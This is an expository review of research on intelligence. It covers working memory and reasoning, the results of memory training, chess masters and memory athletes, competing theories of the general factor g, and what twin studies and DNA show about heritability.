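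Some of that overlap came from the choice of tests. Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (2023), in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, point out that both sets included arithmetic, so people who were good with numbers had an advantage on both. Among the later estimates they review, a meta-analysis of 86 samples found an average correlation of 0.48, but other researchers reanalysed its data with different methods and got 0.85. A separate meta-analysis, limited to 14 data sets that isolated what several tests had in common, found 0.72.

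Testing conditions can also inflate the correlation between working memory and reasoning. Chuderski (2022), in *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations*, cites a study in which it fell from 0.94 to 0.74 once the analysis allowed for motivation, anxiety, openness to experience and age. In another, working memory and reasoning shared all their variance when the reasoning tests had a strict time limit, but only 36 per cent when people had almost unlimited time. Under time pressure, few people reach the hardest items, which need the most reasoning. A fair estimate for ordinary testing conditions is a correlation of about 0.7, or half the variance, and it is probably lower when people can take their time.

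### Slots, attention or bindings

The simplest explanation of the limit is that working memory has a fixed number of slots, about four in most adults, and that some people have one or two more. Someone with few slots would fail at problems with many parts. Researchers tried to test such explanations by checking whether working memory matters more for test items that require people to hold more in mind. In *Intelligence test items varying in capacity demands*, Frischkorn and Oberauer (2021) simulated three models in which limited storage causes differences in reasoning. Depending on the details of the test, the models produced almost any pattern across easy and hard items, so such studies can neither confirm nor refute the slot account.

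A second explanation is that people differ less in storage than in their control of attention. In *Beyond Working Memory Capacity* (Lee and Engle, 2026), this control includes maintaining a goal, resisting distraction and letting go of information that is no longer useful. People who score low on span tasks are more likely to notice their own name in a voice they have been told to ignore. Lee and Engle propose that span tasks mainly require maintaining information, whereas reasoning tests depend more on abandoning failed ideas. *Working Memory Capacity Depends on Attention Control, but Not Selective Attention* also found that attention control explained differences in capacity, but the ability to filter out irrelevant information did not.

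The third explanation concerns bindings, the temporary links between elements and their places, such as which word came third in a list or which number belongs where. On this view, people can usually keep the elements available but lose track of how they fit together. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, asked people to recall randomly chosen words from lists of different lengths. They made more mistakes with longer lists, mostly by giving another word from the same list and very rarely by giving one that was not on it. This is hard to explain if items simply drop out of a full store.

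In *What is working memory capacity, and how can we measure it?*, Wilhelm, Hildebrandt and Oberauer (2013) compared the accounts in 262 adults. Working memory capacity correlated 0.83 with reasoning, and the ability to form bindings was statistically indistinguishable from capacity. The ability to suppress a wrong response, a standard measure of attention control, was unrelated to capacity. But the two tasks meant to measure this ability did not correlate with each other (0.008), so they may not have measured a general ability. Lee and Engle blame unreliable measures for many of the older negative results. They also count forming bindings as a use of controlled attention, which makes their account hard to distinguish from the binding account.

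Li and Birney (2026), in *Relational Integration and Attentional Control Are Crucial to Fluid Intelligence Together*, tried to separate the ability to combine relations from the ability to control attention. They showed 146 people grids of nine three-digit numbers and asked them to look for a row or column whose final digits were all the same, all different or in ascending order. These rules differ in how many relations a person must combine. The researchers separately varied the distracting digits and how much of the grid changed from one trial to the next. Only measures that included both demands predicted fluid intelligence. The drop in performance from having to combine more relations was not related to it on its own, and neither was the drop from having to control attention.

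Bindings are probably the best description of what people lose when working memory is overloaded. They also fit the finding, cited by Wilhelm and colleagues, that tasks in which people compare relations predict reasoning even when all the information stays in view, so people don't have to remember it. Researchers don't yet know whether some people form better bindings because they control their attention better.

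### An experiment with an overloaded mind

Correlations can't show whether a small working memory makes people reason badly, so Hagemann and colleagues artificially reduced people's working memory. Sixty students worked on 18 items from a difficult matrix test while a metronome beat once a second. One group said a random digit at each beat, which takes up attention because people have to avoid falling into a pattern. A second group repeatedly counted from 1 to 4, which occupies the inner voice, and a third pressed four keys in a circle, which occupies spatial memory. A fourth group only listened to the metronome. Saying random digits lowered the matrix scores, but the other two tasks had no effect.

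The researchers then repeated the experiment with 60 other students and replaced the matrices with three working memory tasks. The table gives the share of the variance in scores that the extra tasks explained.

| Main task | Reliability | All four groups | Random digits against the other three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix reasoning | 0.70 | 13% | 15% |
| Shifting letters through the alphabet | 0.87 | 36% | 30% |
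| Remembering answers to equations | 0.93 | 48% | 23% |
| Remembering the direction of rotated letters | 0.85 | 32% | 17% |

Hagemann and colleagues conclude that working memory affects reasoning but that reasoning involves much more. The first part is convincing because the students who had to produce random digits were chosen at random. The second part rests on the digits having a smaller effect on matrices than on the memory tasks, and some of that difference comes from measurement noise. Dividing the figures in the last column by each test's reliability gives 21 per cent for the matrices and 20 to 34 per cent for the memory tasks. However, counting and key-pressing also impaired two of the memory tasks, so the last column understates how much the random digits disrupted them. Those lighter loads did not affect the matrices at all, which is the clearest difference between the two kinds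 of test. Span tasks therefore depend partly on storing sounds and positions, which matrix reasoning hardly needs.

The 15 per cent depends on how demanding the extra task was compared with how much the students already differed. A harder task would have produced a larger figure, so the 15 per cent does not measure how much of the natural variation in reasoning comes from working memory.

### Training working memory

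If a small working memory limits reasoning, enlarging it should help. A widely discussed early experiment seemed to confirm this, but better-controlled experiments did not reproduce its result. In the early experiment, participants practised a task called dual n-back for about 25 minutes a day over 8 to 19 days. They followed two streams of items at once and reported whenever an item matched the one a set number of steps earlier. Afterwards, they improved more on matrix tests than people who had not trained. In one of the better-controlled experiments, described by Hagemann and colleagues, people improved by 44 per cent on the practised task after 20 days but improved no more than the control groups on matrix tests.

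Across 87 studies, working memory training improved performance on the practised tasks by about 0.8 standard deviations, on other working memory tasks by 0.3, and on broader abilities by less than 0.1. Rodas, Asimakopoulou and Greene (2024), in *Can we enhance working memory?*, pooled 33 comparisons with 2,729 healthy adults and found that training raised fluid intelligence by 0.007 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.105 to 0.118. On the IQ scale, that is a gain of about a tenth of a point, and the upper end of the interval is about two points. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, likewise conclude that cognitive training has no overall effect on abilities unlike the ones people practised.

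If the correlation of 0.7 between working memory and reasoning were entirely causal, a gain of 0.3 standard deviations in working memory would raise reasoning by about 0.2 standard deviations, or three IQ points. The pooled result of the training experiments rules out an effect of that size. The correlation may be only partly causal. Alternatively, trained people may learn tricks that work on several memory tasks without gaining any capacity, in which case the experiments never tested whether greater capacity improves reasoning.

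A trial with schoolchildren had more favourable results. In *The Impact of Working Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills*, Berger, Fehr and colleagues (2020) found lasting gains in working memory. The children also improved in geometry, reading and a matrix test, though these gains became fully visible only after 12 to 13 months. Three to four years later, the trained children were about 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic track of secondary school. Most training studies test people soon after the last session, so they would miss a benefit that builds up through a year of better learning. The trial is a serious exception, but it needs to be repeated before it can outweigh the other evidence.

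### What chess masters remember

The main question about long-term memory is how much of an exceptional performance comes from an unusual brain and how much from knowledge and technique. The classic evidence for knowledge comes from chess. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a good club player and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each. On boards with about 25 pieces, the master replaced about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were arranged randomly, all three players replaced only three or four correctly.

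A generally better memory would have helped the master with both kinds of board. Chase and Simon concluded that he saw familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, where the beginner saw single pieces. Both could hold only a handful of units at once, but each of the master's units contained more pieces. By later estimates, a master knows tens of thousands of such patterns, which take years of play to learn.

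With only three participants, the experiment could not detect small differences. In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Simon reviewed further studies and found that stronger players usually remember random positions slightly better too, though the advantage is far smaller than on real positions. This could mean that stronger players have somewhat better memories, but random boards also contain a few familiar patterns by chance, and someone who knows more patterns will notice more of them.

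### From seven digits to eighty

A good method can have similar effects on meaningless material. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), by Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon, describes a student, SF, who began with a normal span of seven digits. He practised for about 230 hours over some twenty months, listening to digits at one per second and repeating them, and by the end he could repeat 79.

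SF was a keen runner and turned groups of three or four digits into running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He turned numbers that made no sense as times into ages or dates, and arranged the groups in a hierarchy so that he could recall them in order. After an hour's session, he could recall most of the digits he had heard that day, so he was storing them in long-term memory. His working memory does not seem to have grown, because when the researchers switched from digits to letters, his span fell back to about six.

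Competitors in memory championships mostly use the method of loci, in which they imagine a familiar route and place a vivid image of each item along it. Martin Dresler and colleagues, in *Mnemonic Training Reshapes Brain Networks to Support Superior Memory* (2017), tested 23 of the world's top 50 memory athletes and a comparison group with the same average age and intelligence. The athletes recalled about 71 of 72 words, and the comparison group recalled about 40.

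Dresler's team then randomly divided 51 people with no experience of such techniques into three groups. One group practised the method of loci for half an hour a day over six weeks, another trained working memory, and the third did nothing. At the start, the groups recalled an average of 26 to 30 of the 72 words. Afterwards, the method-of-loci group recalled 35 more, the working-memory group 11 more and the untrained group 7 more. Four months later, without further training, the method-of-loci group was still more than 20 words above its starting level. Brain scans showed that this group's patterns of communication between brain regions had become more like those of the athletes.

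The training brought beginners close to the champions' scores on this word list, which is strong evidence that method matters. It does not show that anyone could become a champion, because the list was too easy to separate the best from the very good. Competitions also reward speed, which takes years of practice and perhaps some talent.

### Remembering without trying

Some people remember an extraordinary amount without a deliberate method. People with highly superior autobiographical memory can say what they did on most days since late childhood, which day of the week it was and often what was in the news. Researchers have checked many of these reports against diaries and public records and confirmed them. In 2012, Aurora LePort and colleagues examined 11 such people and found that they did about as well as others on most laboratory memory tests, including repeating digits. A later study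 by LePort's group found that they recalled no more than other people about the previous week but far more about days a month, a year or ten years earlier. They seem to take in a normal amount and lose much less of it. Many of them habitually go over their past, which may help them remember it, though they may also do this because they remember it so well.

People with highly superior autobiographical memory reconstruct the past from fragments, as others do, though they have more fragments to work with. Lawrence Patihis and colleagues, in *False memories in highly superior autobiographical memory individuals* (2013), tested 20 of them and 38 other people. After studying lists of related words, such as *bed*, *rest* and *dream*, those with superior memory falsely recognized an absent word like *sleep* about as often as the others did. After reading a misleading account of an event they had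 seen in photographs, they adopted its errors at least as readily. When the researchers mentioned nonexistent footage of a plane crashing in Pennsylvania on 11 September 2001, 20 per cent of those with superior memory claimed to have seen it, against 29 per cent of the comparison group.

Savants, who have a developmental condition such as autism and an ability far above their general level, are the strongest evidence that exceptional memory can come from an unusual brain. Kim Peek, an American born without the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain, was said to know thousands of books by heart. Claims like this rest mainly on demonstrations, and nobody tested more than a small part of what was claimed.

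Researchers who have tested savants closely have often found that knowledge plays a role. In 1985, John Sloboda, Beate Hermelin and Neil O'Connor played piano pieces to an autistic man, NP. Within about 12 minutes, he could play a 64-bar piece by Grieg almost without error. He did much worse with a shorter piece by Bartók that did not follow the familiar rules of harmony, just as the chess master did with random boards. NP evidently knew a lot about how conventional music works. Researchers have not yet explained how savants acquire such knowledge, often early and without teaching, but an unusual brain and an intense interest could each contribute.

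### Memory feats and general intelligence

In ordinary learning, people who remember more also tend to be more intelligent. Wilhelm and colleagues also had their participants learn long lists of arbitrary pairs and tested them after a delay filled with other tasks. Recall correlated 0.78 with reasoning, nearly as strongly as working memory capacity did. Most of the exceptional performances are much more weakly related to intelligence, or have no relation to it that researchers have detected.

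A 2016 meta-analysis by Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues found a modest correlation of 0.24 between fluid reasoning and chess skill. The correlation was stronger among children and unranked players than among adults and ranked players, which suggests that intelligence matters more for learning the game than for differences in skill among people who already play well. SF, a student who greatly increased his memory for digits through practice, had average intelligence for a university student.

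In 2003, Eleanor Maguire and colleagues compared ten superior memorizers, most of them championship competitors, with ten other people and found no significant difference in intelligence or brain structure. With groups this small, only a gap of about 14 IQ points or more would have been significant, so memory athletes may still be somewhat brighter than average. Dresler's comparison gives firmer evidence that intelligence does not explain their performance, because the memory athletes recalled 31 more words than people with equal intelligence scores.

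Superior autobiographical memory does not require high intelligence either. The first person researchers described with it, a woman known as AJ, had an IQ in the average range. Peek's IQ was 87 and NP's was about 60. But general ability still matters to some extent, even among savants. Patricia Howlin and colleagues studied 137 autistic people in 2009 and found no savant skills in anyone with a nonverbal IQ below 50.

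## Whether general intelligence has one cause or many

Mental speed and working memory both correlate with general intelligence, but experiments that changed one or the other did little to improve reasoning. So it is still unclear what, if anything, the general factor corresponds to in the mind or brain. Psychologists have argued about this since Spearman, and three rival accounts explain the positive manifold (the positive correlations among scores on different mental tests) without a single cause.

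### One property of the brain

Spearman suggested that people differ in a kind of mental energy that every task draws on. Jensen's version was more careful. As *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) recounts, he denied that g is a mental process such as perception or memory, because researchers could discover a process by observing one person but must compare many people to discover a factor like g. He thought of g as a property, such as the speed of mental operations, that affects all mental processes. A computer's clock speed is a rough analogy, since it affects every program but is not itself a program.

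The best evidence for such a property is that the general factor hardly depends on which tests people take, as long as the tests are varied. In *Just one g*, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) analysed the scores of 436 adults on three different batteries, and the three general factors correlated at 0.99 or higher. *Still just 1 g* (2008), the follow-up, compared five batteries in 500 Dutch seamen. The correlations were at least 0.95, except for some involving a short test of four similar matrix tasks, the lowest of which was 0.77. Floyd, Reynolds and colleagues (2013) also found strong correlations among the general factors of six children's tests in *Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests the Same?*

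The general factor also accounts for most of the power of ability tests to predict performance in school and job training. Kaufman (2012) found that the general factor of children's ability tests correlated at 0.83 on average with the general factor of their school achievement tests. In 1991, Malcolm Ree and James Earles examined about 78,000 US Air Force recruits in 82 training courses. Once they knew a recruit's general factor score, scores on specific abilities added very little to their prediction of how well the recruit would do in training, even though the courses prepared people for very different jobs.

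However, g could predict well without being a cause. Socioeconomic status, for example, combines income, education and occupation into one number that predicts health well, but it isn't a separate thing that produces those three. The agreement between test batteries is stronger evidence of a common cause, but it can also arise without one, as a model described below shows.

The main weakness of the single-cause view is that nobody has found the cause. Kovacs and Conway call the condition of white matter, the fibres that connect brain regions, a promising candidate, but it explains only about 10 per cent of the variance in g. They also note that brain damage can impair verbal ability and leave spatial ability intact, or the reverse, which should not happen if people used one general ability for both. Defenders can reply that the damage affects specific abilities below g. Kovacs and Conway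 find this hard to accept, but the evidence from brain damage does little to weaken Jensen's version, in which the cause is a property that all brain regions share, because an injury to one region need not change that property.

### Thomson's overlapping elements

In 1916, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without any general ability. He supposed that the mind contains many small, independent elements and that each test draws on a random sample of them. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

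Suppose there are 100 elements, which vary independently and equally among people, and a test score is the sum of the 50 elements that the test draws on. A second test also draws on 50. Each element in the first test has an even chance of being in the second, so on average the tests share 25. Their correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of the product of the two sample sizes:

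r = 25 / √(50 × 50) = 0.5

The overlap varies by chance, but nearly all pairs of tests share 20 to 30 elements, which gives correlations between 0.4 and 0.6. A battery of such tests would have a clear positive manifold even though the elements are unrelated to one another.

In a many-cause model, two tests that draw on shares p₁ and p₂ of the elements have an average correlation of √(p₁ × p₂). A single-cause model gives the same figure if the tests' correlations with g are set at √p₁ and √p₂, because in that model the correlation between two tests is the product of their correlations with g. Kovacs and Conway cite a mathematical demonstration that no statistical method can distinguish the two kinds of model, so the choice between them has to rest on other evidence.

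Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck thought that such evidence counted against Thomson. If g comes from sampling, the tests that correlate most strongly with it should be those that draw on the most elements, but some very narrow tests also correlate strongly with it. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem to have much in common but correlate only modestly. And if every test draws on elements scattered at random, brain damage should impair performance generally, but its effects are sometimes very specific. These are good objections to random sampling, but they are weaker against the broader idea that tests share components, because the sharing may follow a pattern.

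### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, propose that abilities start out unrelated and come to correlate because each supports the growth of the others. A child with a better short-term memory develops better strategies, for example, and better strategies make memory more efficient. The theory, known as mutualism, borrows its mathematics from ecology, where biologists use similar equations for species that benefit from one another. Each ability x grows according to

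dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where the sum covers all the other abilities j. The left side is the rate of growth. On the right, a determines how steeply the ability grows, and K is the limit it would reach on its own, which depends on such things as the brain systems it uses. The first term describes growth that slows down near this limit. The second adds the help from other abilities, and the coupling M gives the strength of that help. Growth stops when each ability equals its own limit plus the help it receives. With two abilities and a coupling of 0.3, that happens when

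x₁ = K₁ + 0.3x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + 0.3x₁

Solving the two equations gives x₁ = (K₁ + 0.3K₂) / 0.91 and x₂ = (K₂ + 0.3K₁) / 0.91. Someone with both limits at 10 ends up at 14.3 on both abilities. Someone whose first limit is 12 instead ends up at 16.5 on the first and 14.9 on the second, so the second ability also benefits. If the two limits vary independently among people and by the same amount, each affects one ability at full weight and the other at 0.3 of that weight. The correlation between the finished abilities is therefore

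r = (0.3 + 0.3) / (1 + 0.3²) = 0.6 / 1.09 = 0.55

Van der Maas and colleagues also simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities each. The abilities had independent limits, with a coupling of 0.05 between every pair. They correlated at about 0.5, and a single general factor fitted the data well. Because all pairs have the same expected correlation, dividing the sixteen abilities into two batteries of eight would give two general factors that correlate almost perfectly. This correlation, the best evidence for a single cause, would therefore appear even without one. When the researchers made the couplings stronger within groups of abilities than between them, the simulation produced a hierarchy like the one in human test data, with group factors below a general one.

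Simulated people still differ in their overall level, because some have higher limits on average. But one person may have a high level because of excellent memory, and another because they have no weak points. In the sixteen-ability model, each limit correlates at only 0.25 (1/√16) with the overall level. If real minds work like this, researchers looking for the basis of g in the brain should find many modest correlations and no very strong one, which is roughly what they have found. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that a variable that correlated perfectly with g would be the best evidence against their model.

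### A shared bottleneck

Kovacs and Conway agree with Thomson that tests correlate because they share processes, but they don't think the sharing is random. In their process overlap theory, answering a test item typically requires both processes specific to its content, such as verbal or spatial ones, and executive processes, which keep a goal in mind, update information and suppress wrong responses. Executive processes contribute to tests of every kind, but the specific ones contribute only to tests with similar content, which, as Burgoyne (2022) explains, is why similar tests form clusters.

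The theory also differs from Thomson's in how the processes combine. Thomson added his elements together, so strength in one could make up for weakness in another. Kovacs and Conway allow this within a domain, such as among verbal processes, but not between domains. A person has to meet the demands of every domain to solve an item, so the chance of success is a product:

P(correct) = P(executive) × P(specific)

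Weak executive processes act as a bottleneck, so differences in verbal or spatial skill have less effect on test performance. For example, one person might have a 0.9 chance of managing the verbal part of a test item and another a 0.5 chance. If both have a 0.9 chance of managing the executive part, they solve the item 81 and 45 per cent of the time, a difference of 36 points. If both have only a 0.3 chance on the executive part, they solve it 27 and 15 per cent of the time, and the difference shrinks to 12 points.

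Experiments by the neuroscientist John Duncan give an example of executive failure. People watched two streams of letters and digits and read aloud the letters in one of them. Near the end of each trial, a symbol indicated which stream to follow from then on. Some people regularly ignored the symbol, although they could repeat the instruction correctly both before and after the task. Nearly everyone with a fluid IQ below 85 did this, but hardly anyone above 100. When the experimenters pointed out the errors after each trial, the same people performed normally, so they had understood the task but lost track of part of it.

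On this account, g results from the correlations rather than causing them. Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that an IQ score is an index of specific abilities. In the studies they cite, fluid reasoning correlates with g at 0.93 or more. They can explain this because reasoning tests make heavy executive demands and depend little on any particular content.

Not all defenders of g have seen process overlap theory as a threat, as *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016) shows. The title's claim has some merit, because if a small set of processes affects nearly every test, Jensen's followers could call their joint effect g. The two sides would then disagree mainly about whether people differ in those processes along one dimension or several.

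Kovacs and Conway argue that general intelligence has several causes. They cite evidence that elementary tasks each correlate with g but not with one another, and that none correlates with IQ above 0.30. The second claim is too strong, since four-choice reaction times in Der and Deary's Scottish sample correlated with IQ much more strongly than that. The idea that several executive processes underlie general intelligence is also hard to refute. When two tests of executive control fail to correlate, as in Wilhelm and colleagues' study, supporters can always say that the tests involve separate processes, but one of the tests may be poor.

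### Where the predictions differ

The accounts lead to different expectations about training, childhood and people of low ability, though not always precise ones.

| Account | After training one ability | In early childhood | At low ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cause | Others stay the same unless the cause itself changes | General factor can be strong from the start | No clear prediction |
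| Random sampling | Others improve if they share the trained elements | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Mutualism | Others improve a little, after a delay | Correlations begin weak and grow | No simple pattern |
| Process overlap | Others improve if executive processes improve | No clear prediction | Stronger correlations |

Training results seem to favour a single cause that practice does not change. In the trials that Rodas and colleagues pooled, working memory training had almost no effect on fluid intelligence. Kovacs and Conway themselves doubt that learning in one domain helps distant ones as much as mutualism requires.

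But mutualism requires little transfer between abilities. In the sixteen-ability model, raising the limit on one ability by a standard deviation improves that ability by 0.84 standard deviations and each of the others by only 0.14, and only after growth has settled again. This is slightly more transfer than the pooled trials allow, but most of those trials tested adults soon after training. The school trial by Berger and colleagues, which found delayed benefits, fits mutualism better than a fixed g, though it is only one trial. Supporters of process overlap can say that the training improved skill at particular tasks and left executive processes unchanged. That may be true, but they could say the same about almost any negative result.

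*Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested mutualism's prediction that the general factor strengthens during childhood, using data from 5,200 people aged 2½ to 90. The general factor became slightly stronger up to about age 10, but much or all of the increase came from differences in the number of subtests that each age group took. This result neither confirmed nor refuted mutualism. When van der Maas and colleagues raised the coupling in their mutualism simulation from 0.05 to 0.065, the general factor reached full strength before average ability had begun to rise, so in real children it could be in place before age 2½, the youngest age tested. Their simulation of a single cause also produced a general factor that grew stronger with development, so an increase would not have distinguished the two explanations. Data from infants would be more telling. One study that van der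 Maas and colleagues cite found much weaker correlations between subtests at 7 and 12 months than psychologists usually find in older children.

A more direct test is whether one ability predicts later growth in another. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Children* (Kievit, 2019) repeated with children aged 6 to 8 a test that Kievit's group had first run with people aged 14 to 25. In the first study, people with larger vocabularies improved more in matrix reasoning over about a year and a half, and better reasoners gained more vocabulary. Models with these mutual effects fit the changes better than one in which a developing g drove both abilities. PsyPost's *Reasoning and memory skills build on each other in growing children* describes a similar result for reasoning and associative learning in 160 Chinese pupils tested three times, a year apart.

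These studies are the best evidence for mutualism, but they are not experiments. A child with a large vocabulary may also have better schooling or more educated parents, either of which would help with reasoning too. Hofman (2024) concludes that a model must include coupling to describe such data accurately, but that g and mutualism could both contribute to the remaining correlations.

The clearest prediction of process overlap theory is that scores on different tests correlate more strongly among people of low ability. Suppose that people's chances of passing the executive, verbal and spatial parts of test items vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.15, and that the verbal and spatial chances average 0.7. If the executive chance averages 0.8, verbal and spatial scores correlate at 0.43. If it averages 0.4, they correlate at 0.73, because executive failures cause a larger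 share of the errors on both tests.

In 1927 Spearman reported that test scores correlate more strongly among people of low ability, and Kovacs and Conway cite several later studies that found the same. They add that the general factor explains less of the variance in countries with higher average scores, and that correlations between tests have weakened as scores have risen over the generations. But van der Maas and colleagues found in 2006 that studies had not replicated the effect consistently. Easy tests can also create it artificially, because able people all score near the maximum and the remaining differences between them are mostly noise. The pattern is some evidence for process overlap, but not enough to decide the question.

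A single cause is still possible, but the evidence people usually cite for it doesn't require one. A single cause also doesn't easily explain the mutual effects between growing abilities, and mutualism doesn't easily explain the lack of transfer. A mixture of these accounts seems more likely than any one alone, and van der Maas and colleagues themselves say that a full explanation may need elements of all of them.

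### Taking the scale beyond people

If a single property causes g, another kind of mind might share it, provided the property isn't unique to nerve cells. Researchers could look for a counterpart to efficient information processing, for example. Krakauer mentions evidence of a general factor in mice, which suggests that one can exist without language or schooling. This evidence doesn't identify the cause, because mice, like humans, grow up, have limited attention and use overlapping brain systems.

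If the general factor arises from mutualism, in which abilities strengthen one another, it depends on how human abilities develop. In the two-ability example, the correlation is 0.55, so someone whose vocabulary is two standard deviations above average has an expected reasoning score about 1.1 standard deviations above average (0.55 × 2). If the abilities did not strengthen each other, the best guess for that person's reasoning would be the average. Machines acquire their abilities differently, so researchers would have to measure how those abilities correlate across many machines, as some have begun to do, before inferring one ability from another.

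Process overlap raises a further problem, which Kovacs and Conway illustrate with a matrix puzzle made of coloured shapes. Solving it requires colour vision, but if everyone in a population sees colours well, colour vision does not affect who scores higher. Among people with impaired colour vision, it could explain much of the difference in scores. A machine might keep track of its goal easily but fail to recognize the shapes. Its low score would then come from weakness in an ability that hardly varies among human test takers, so the predictions psychologists make from a low human score would not apply to it.

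## What genes, brains, schooling and knowledge explain

The rival accounts of the general factor explain why mental abilities tend to correlate, but not why one person ranks above another. Researchers have looked for the reasons in people's genes, brains and upbringing. They often start by estimating heritability, the share of the differences in intelligence within one population that is associated with genetic differences.

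### What a heritability estimate means

In the simplest case, genetic differences produce some of the variance in test scores (V_G) and everything else, including measurement error, produces the rest (V_E). Heritability is then

h² = V_G / (V_G + V_E)

Both terms describe a population, so a heritability of 50 per cent does not mean that half of anyone's intelligence comes from genes. If all children went to equally good schools, V_E would shrink and heritability would rise, although nobody's genes had changed.

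The heritability estimate also doesn't show how genes affect a trait. In 1972 the sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a country that keeps red-haired children out of school. Those children would read badly, and because hair colour is genetic, a twin study would show that reading ability is partly heritable, even though the school rule caused the difference.

Heritability also does not limit how much a trait can change. In phenylketonuria, an inherited condition, a component of ordinary food builds up in the blood and damages the brain, but a special diet from birth prevents most of the damage. Height is highly heritable, yet average height rose greatly in the twentieth century, as did performance on IQ tests.

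Heritability within groups does not explain differences between them either. The geneticist Richard Lewontin illustrated this in 1970 with two handfuls of seed from the same mixed sack, one sown in good soil and one in poor. Plants within each plot share soil, so their differences in height are all genetic, but the difference between the plots' average heights comes entirely from the soil.

### Twins at different ages

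Most estimates come from comparing identical twins, who have virtually the same DNA, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genetic differences between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, the extra resemblance of identical twins comes from the other half, so researchers double it:

h² = 2 × (r_identical − r_fraternal)

If identical twins' scores correlate at 0.80 and fraternal twins' scores at 0.50, heritability is 0.60. The other 0.20 of the identical twins' correlation comes from surroundings that twins share, and the remaining 0.20 of the variance comes from individual experience and measurement error.

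*Genetics and intelligence differences* (Plomin and Deary, 2014) puts the heritability of intelligence at about 20 per cent in infancy, 40 per cent in adolescence and 60 per cent in adulthood, with some evidence for 80 per cent later in life. Estimates for any one age vary. A 2010 analysis of 11,000 twin pairs, which *Longitudinal genetic studies of cognitive characteristics* summarizes, found 41 per cent at age 9, 55 per cent at 12 and 66 per cent at 17.

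Genes matter more to test scores even as people accumulate experience. Largely the same genetic differences affect them at different ages, which suggests that new genes becoming active is not the main reason. Plomin and Deary think it more likely that children increasingly choose experiences that suit them. If a child's genes make reading slightly easier, the child reads more and gains vocabulary, and twin studies would count the whole gain as genetic. High heritability in adults can therefore reflect a great deal of learning.

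Twins raised in different families provide a check on the assumption about equally similar surroundings. *Sources of human psychological differences* (1990), which reports on more than 100 sets of separated twins or triplets, associated about 70 per cent of the variance in IQ with genetic variation. *IQ differences of identical twins reared apart* (2025), a reanalysis that complicates this finding, reports that earlier work typically found a difference of about 8 points between separated identical twins. But according to ScienceAlert's *Identical twins can have significant IQ differences*, when researchers sorted 87 pairs by how similar their schooling was, twins with very different schooling were about 15 points apart, compared with an average of 17 points for two random strangers. Only 10 pairs were in that group, too few for a reliable figure, but the result is a reminder that most separated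 twins grew up in fairly similar circumstances.

### What DNA predicts

Geneticists also study DNA directly, comparing hundreds of thousands of people to find variants that are slightly more common among high scorers. They add up the variants a person carries, each weighted by its estimated effect, to get a polygenic score. According to *The distance between genotype and human intelligence is long*, a single variant typically accounts for only 0.01 to 0.02 per cent of the variance, so there is no gene for intelligence in any useful sense.

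Polygenic scores predict intelligence modestly. PsyPost's *How well can genetic scores predict IQ* describes a meta-analysis of nine independent samples in which the scores correlated with IQ at about 0.25, and so explained about 6 per cent of the variance. In *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, Lin and Plomin (2025) did better by combining a score for intelligence with one for years of education. In about 10,000 white British twins, the combined score predicted almost none of the variance in infancy but 12 per cent by early adulthood. Some of the rise may come from better tests at later ages, since testing at ages two to four relied partly on parents' vocabulary checklists.

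Even 12 per cent leaves a lot of uncertainty about an individual. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.35, so someone whose polygenic score is one standard deviation above average has an expected IQ of about 105. But the IQs of people with that score have a standard deviation of 14 points, almost as large as the 15 in the whole population. The scores were developed mostly from samples of Europeans and predict less well in people of other ancestries, so comparing the average scores of different populations is misleading.

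Part of the prediction does not come from a person's own genes. Parents who pass on variants associated with education may also read more to their children, and people with similar education tend to marry each other. Researchers can separate these effects from those of the child's own genes because each child receives a random half of each parent's DNA.

Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026), in *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, used this approach with 4,968 British children and their parents. They compared the IQs of four-year-olds one standard deviation apart on a polygenic score for the cognitive side of education. Allowing for the parents' scores reduced the difference by about two points but did not eliminate it. The association grew with age, and this growth seemed to come from the children's own genes. A score for the non-cognitive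 side of education had no detectable effect of its own. Estimates of how much prediction weakens within families range from a slight drop to a drop of about half, depending on the score and the sample.

### Why the two methods disagree

Twin studies of adults suggest that intelligence has a heritability of 60 per cent or more, while polygenic scores predict 6 to 12 per cent of the variance. Most of this gap arises because geneticists can only roughly estimate the tiny effect of each variant, so a polygenic score captures less than all the variants contribute.

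Another method checks whether unrelated people who share slightly more DNA also have more similar scores, which avoids the problem because it doesn't require estimating individual effects. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied it to whole genomes from the UK Biobank, a large British study of volunteers. They found a heritability of 33 per cent for a short test of fluid intelligence. Comparing relatives in the same study gave 41 per cent, and the difference was within sampling error. Including rare variants had therefore closed most of the gap between the estimates from DNA and from relatives, but both were well below the twin estimates.

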